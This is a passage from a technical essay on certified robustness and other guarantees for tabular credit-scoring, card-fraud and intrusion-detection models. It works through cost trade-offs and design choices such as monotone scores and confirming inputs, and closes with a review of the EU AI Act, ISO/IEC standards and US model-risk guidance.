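| One conformal threshold | 30.5% | 12.5% | 0.413 |
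| Separate threshold for each class | 92.2% | 38.3% | 0.143 |
| Separate thresholds with cost control | 97.7% | 71.9% | 0.021 |

The costs in the last column appear to exclude reviews, since reviewing 71.9% of cases is unlikely to cost so little. Compared with the cost-based threshold, separate class thresholds save 0.197 per case but send 0.383 reviews per case to staff. Even if reviewers never make mistakes, separate thresholds are therefore worthwhile only if a review costs less than about 0.51, or half as much as a false alarm. For 10,000 applications, the lender would need 3,830 reviews, or about 638 hours of work at ten minutes each.

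Attackers can add to this workload by submitting forms designed to make the system abstain. Reviewers also can't spot an overstated income from the form alone, so the lender has to pay for checks with employers or banks as well as for staff time.

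## Choosing a guarantee for a credit, fraud or intrusion-detection model

A lender can hold a valid certificate for every decision and still lose money to fraud. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure and can weaken security. Most of their objections concern how organisations use certificates, so faster or tighter proofs would not resolve them.

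### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate bounds the distance to the nearest input that gets a different decision. It does not show whether somebody has already altered the input. Suppose a model approves everyone who earns at least 2,500, and an applicant who earns 2,200 claims 3,000. The lender can certify the approval for every income down to 2,500, but the approval is still wrong. If the applicant claims 5,000 instead, the certificate gets stronger, because its radius grows from 500 to 2,500. Cullen and colleagues mention that altered inputs may have smaller radii because they tend to lie near the decision boundary, but add that no theory supports this. The tendency may not exist on a form, where a large false figure takes no more effort to write than a small one.

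This objection no longer holds if the lender knows the most that applicants can overstate their income. If nobody overstates it by more than 300, a certificate for incomes from 2,700 to 3,000 proves that an honest application would also have been approved. Cullen and colleagues accept this for attackers who stay within the certified distance, so the disagreement is about whether anyone can know the limit. A lender can at least test an assumed limit by checking payslips for a random sample of approved applications. If 500 checks find no overstatement above 300, the share of approved applications with one is below 0.6%, with 95% confidence. Applicants may change their behaviour, so the lender has to repeat the checks.

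The limit must also use a distance measure that fits the attack. Cullen and colleagues show that a certificate for one distance can miss attacks that use another. Similarly, an L2 certificate covers much smaller changes per column when every column changes at once than when only one does.

Certificates can also help attackers. Suppose a lender rejects an application and reveals that raising the stated income by less than 400 would not change the decision. If that figure is exact, the applicant can claim 400 more and succeed at the next attempt. Without the certificate, the applicant would need about six applications to narrow a range of 6,400 down to 100 by trial and error. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. Promises of recourse disclose similar information, which is another reason to limit them to changes that the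 lender can confirm.

The lender also needs a policy for uncertified approvals. If it treats them like certified ones, an attacker can aim for an uncertified approval, and the certificates prevent no attacks. If it rejects them, it turns away honest applicants too, because requiring a certificate against overstatements of 300 has the same effect as raising the income threshold from 2,500 to 2,800. It is usually better to ask only the applicants with uncertified approvals for a payslip. If they make up 500 of 10,000 applications, the checks take about 83 hours at ten minutes each.

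Cullen and colleagues accept the counterargument that any gain in robustness is worth having, even an incomplete one, but they expect the word "guarantee" to make organisations neglect their other defences. Their main support is an analogy with differential privacy, a mathematical method of protecting personal data, where companies can use formal guarantees as advertising. The concern is plausible, and a lender can reduce the risk by writing down what each guarantee covers in words that a manager without technical training could sign.

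### An order of work

The steps below start with the threat and end with the proof. Each early step can make the later ones easier, because the proof doesn't need to cover entries that nobody can falsify.

1. List every raw input, who can change it, what the change costs them and what they gain.
2. Remove the inputs that are cheap to falsify, or confirm them with someone other than the applicant.
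3. State the rules that the model must obey for every input.
4. Choose a type of model that can obey those rules and that a proof method can handle.
5. Choose the least expensive proof that covers the remaining changes.
6. Attack the complete system, including the feature pipeline, with changes that respect the business rules.
7. Monitor the system after launch. Repeat the random checks, review the cost estimates and renew the proofs whenever the model changes.

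For the loan form, the first two steps might produce this list.

| Entry | Cost of falsifying it | How the lender can confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Income | None | Payslip or bank statement |
| Employment type | None | Employer |
| Region | Low | Proof of address |
| Age | High, because it takes a forged document | Identity document |
| Loan amount and term | Does not apply | Nothing to confirm |

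The last row differs from the others because the applicant is requesting an amount and a term, not stating facts that could be false. An applicant who asks for less receives less, so the decision may properly depend on these entries, and they don't belong in the perturbation set.

Confirming an entry can help much more than a better proof. In the earlier employment example, confirming employment raised the share of correct decisions from 62% to 86%. Confirming it for everyone is therefore worthwhile if each check costs less than 24% of the cost of a wrong decision.

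Other controls limit what an attacker can do with a weakness. The lender can cap the number of applications per person, reject forms that break its business rules before they reach the model, and delay large payments until somebody has reviewed them. Cullen and colleagues note that information-security frameworks such as ISO/IEC 27001 already require risk to be managed continuously and with several kinds of control, but they don't say how a certified radius should feed into those controls. The lender can use the radius to decide which claims to check, as with the payslips above.

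The table below lists the main options, roughly in the order a lender should consider them. The trade-offs come from the experiments described in earlier sections and may not carry over to other datasets.

| Option | What it guarantees | Models | Main assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming an entry | Applicants cannot falsify it | Any | The other source is reliable | Staff time and fees |
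| Leaving columns out | They have no effect on the decision | Any | No other column depends on them | Accuracy fell from 75.5% to 68.5% on card payments |
| Monotonicity | The score never moves the wrong way, for any input | Boosted trees and monotone networks | The chosen direction is right | Detection of Twitter spam accounts fell from 87.0% to 86.7% |
| Trying every combination | Same decision for every combination tried | Any deterministic model | Few entries, each with few values | 2,341 runs for up to two changes among eight columns with ten values each |
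| Exact tree verifier | Same decision throughout a box or cost budget | Tree ensembles | Any business rules used are correct | 0.06 seconds to 68 minutes per row |
| Large-spread trees | Same decision within a radius chosen before training | Specially trained tree ensembles | The radius is large enough | No accuracy lost on web spam, 10 points lost on malware |
| Column groups | Same vote when a few columns take any value | Any deterministic submodels | Each derived column counts with its inputs | The model can miss patterns that combine columns |
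| Neural-network verifier | Same decision throughout a box | Mostly small networks | The deployed arithmetic matches the proof | From under a second to no answer |
| Randomized smoothing | Same vote within a radius, with a 0.1% chance of error | Any | The lender decides by the vote | Up to 100,000 runs per row, and lower accuracy |
| Conformal methods | A limit on the average error rate | Any | New cases resemble the calibration cases | 38% of cases went to review with separate class thresholds |
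| Constrained attack | Nothing, though it can reveal a weakness | Any | Real attackers search no better | Repeated runs of the model |

### Credit scoring with tens of columns

Credit data may have dozens of columns, but applicants control few of them. In the Lending Club data, the lender controls 19 of the 28 columns. Suppose the lender has confirmed employment, address and identity, so income is the only entry an applicant can still falsify. The lender then trains boosted trees whose score never falls as income rises and never rises as the instalment-to-income ratio increases.

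To certify an approval against overstatements of up to 300, the lender subtracts 300 from the stated income, recalculates the ratio and runs the model again. For the applicant who claims 3,000, the second run uses an income of 2,700 and a ratio of 14.8%. If the model still approves, it also approves at every income in between. A manager could sign the following statement.

> We approve an application automatically only if the model would also approve it with a monthly income 300 lower. This relies on our checks of employment, address and identity. It does not cover larger overstatements, and does not mean the applicant will repay.

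The proof takes one extra run per application, or about 0.1 seconds for 10,000 applications at 100,000 rows a second. The loss of accuracy is harder to predict. It was small for Twitter spam accounts, but the lender has to measure it on its own data.

Relying on a proof alone to cover changes to employment as well would be much worse. On credit data, the certified stump ensembles scored barely better than guessing once a single category could change. A lender that cannot confirm employment should therefore consider leaving it out of the model.

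### Card fraud with hundreds of columns

A fraud detector may use hundreds of columns, but the bank calculates many of them, such as the cardholder's average payment over the past month, from its own records. A fraudster with a stolen card number chooses the merchant and the amount, and can fake details of the device, browser and e-mail address. A robustness proof over all the columns would cover many changes that the fraudster cannot make.

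Certifying a model against every combination of fake details would not help the bank, because certified accuracy could not exceed the accuracy of the best model that leaves out the columns containing those details.

The bank can instead run two models. The core model excludes details that are easy to fake and every column computed from them, while the full model uses everything. The bank holds a payment for confirmation if either model flags it, so faking those details cannot clear a payment that the core model has flagged, even if the full model misses it.

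In the earlier spam example, the model without the four columns that are cheapest to fake detected 79.9% of spam links, and the model with all columns detected 99.0%. Flagging every link that either model flags would miss at most 10 links in 1,000 from spammers who fake nothing, and at most 201 from spammers who fake those four columns perfectly. False alarms also add up, so if each model flags 1% of honest payments, the pair flags up to 2%.

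Both models should also give a fraud score that never falls as the amount rises. This rules out the flaw described at the start, where one extra euro could let a fraudulent payment through. The score must also never fall as columns that depend on the amount rise with it, such as its ratio to the cardholder's average. A fraudster may still get a lower score by asking for less, but then steals less. The rule may make it harder to spot the tiny payments that fraudsters use to test stolen cards, so the bank should count recent small payments in a separate column.

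> False device, browser or e-mail details cannot clear a payment that our core model has flagged. Raising the amount never makes a payment look safer. Fraudsters may still succeed if they imitate the cardholder's usual spending or steal smaller sums.

This design needs two runs per payment and no verifier. Its accuracy depends on how much the core model loses, and the 7-point drop on card payments in the table shows that the loss can be substantial. A conformal limit on missed fraud can supplement the design, but the bank should treat it as a monitoring tool, because it can fail as soon as criminals adopt a new scheme.

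### Intrusion detection from traffic statistics

An intrusion detector typically uses statistics computed from network traffic, such as the number of packets and their average size. Attackers can add packets and connections, but they cannot remove the ones their attack needs. A useful guarantee is therefore that adding traffic never hides an attack.

Whether a model can have this guarantee depends on its columns. Suppose an attacker sends 10 packets of 1,000 bytes and adds 90 packets of 100 bytes.

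| Statistic | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number of packets | 10 | 100 |
| Total bytes | 10,000 | 19,000 |
| Largest packet | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Average packet | 1,000 | 190 |

Extra traffic cannot lower a count, a total or a maximum, but it can move an average in either direction. The operator should therefore use only counts, totals and maxima over fixed periods, and train a model whose score never falls when any of them rises. The guarantee then covers any amount of added traffic and needs no rules about how the columns relate.

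> If our detector would flag a machine's traffic in a given hour, an attacker cannot hide it by adding packets or connections in that hour. This guarantee does not cover attackers who work more slowly, use several machines or tamper with our sensors.

Checking takes no extra time once the model is in use, but it could cause many more false alarms. A backup server that sends a lot of legitimate traffic will look suspicious, and the model can no longer use the average packet size to recognise it. If the false positive rate rose by only 0.4 percentage points, as it did for spam accounts, a network with 10 million legitimate connections a day would produce 40,000 more alarms a day. The operator could exempt known busy machines, but the guarantee would then not apply to them.

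Randomized smoothing keeps the averages but covers only limited changes. A boosted-tree model that classifies 100,000 rows a second can certify about 500 connections a second with 200 noisy copies of each. The operator should also attack the detector with real traffic slowed down or split between machines, since neither guarantee covers these changes.

### What the law and the standards require

None of the European, American and international rules described here requires a proof of robustness. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 15*) requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must take measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate" and declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use. The article sets no perturbation size or minimum certified accuracy. Nolte et al., in *Robustness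 and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find shortcomings in these provisions and compare their legal terms with those used in machine-learning research.

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, moved their starting date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. A system already in use by the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

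According to the Bank of Finland, the Act's high-risk list includes systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals but excepts systems used to detect financial fraud. The law firm William Fry reads this exception as applying when fraud detection is the main intended purpose, so a lender that uses one model for both credit and fraud should take legal advice. An intrusion detector could count as high-risk if it were a safety component of critical infrastructure. The 2026 regulation limits "safety component" to systems intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, which probably excludes most detectors on office networks.

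Standards will fill in some of the detail. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft European standard on cybersecurity under Article 15, went out for comment in May 2026. It has clauses on adversarial testing, acceptance criteria, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, and preventing and detecting evasion, but no clause heading mentions formal proof. In July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), an overview from Luxembourg, listed a published European standard on quality management but none devoted to robustness. A separate part on accuracy started only in August, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*.

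The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), explains how to select and apply formal methods to prove robustness. Under the standard, statistics are enough to demonstrate robustness, but proving it requires formal analysis. Users must define the inputs covered, the outputs and the property to prove. The standard is voluntary and covers only neural networks, so it does not apply to boosted trees. It also notes that formal methods can scale poorly.

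According to the same standard, global properties are easier to specify when each input has a meaning of its own, as in aircraft collision-avoidance systems. This favours tabular data, because a lender can say how a higher income should affect a score, while nobody can say how a single pixel should affect an image classifier's output.

ISO/IEC 24029-3, a companion standard on statistical methods, explicitly includes tabular data. Its December 2025 draft, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, would require developers to specify the expected perturbations, justify their thresholds, test meaningful combinations of perturbations and repeat the assessment during operation. Voting on the draft has closed, but ISO/IEC still lists the standard as under development.

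American banking regulators replaced their guidance on model risk on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* recommends testing models, comparing their predictions with real outcomes, and monitoring them in use. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, so regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that the regulators also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models.

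The guidance covers statistical models and conventional AI, including boosted trees, but excludes generative AI. It also excludes fixed rule-based processes that involve no statistical, economic or financial theory, which probably include the check that rejects inconsistent forms and the code that recalculates the instalment. A certificate may depend on both, so a bank that relies on such a certificate should test and document them as carefully as the model.
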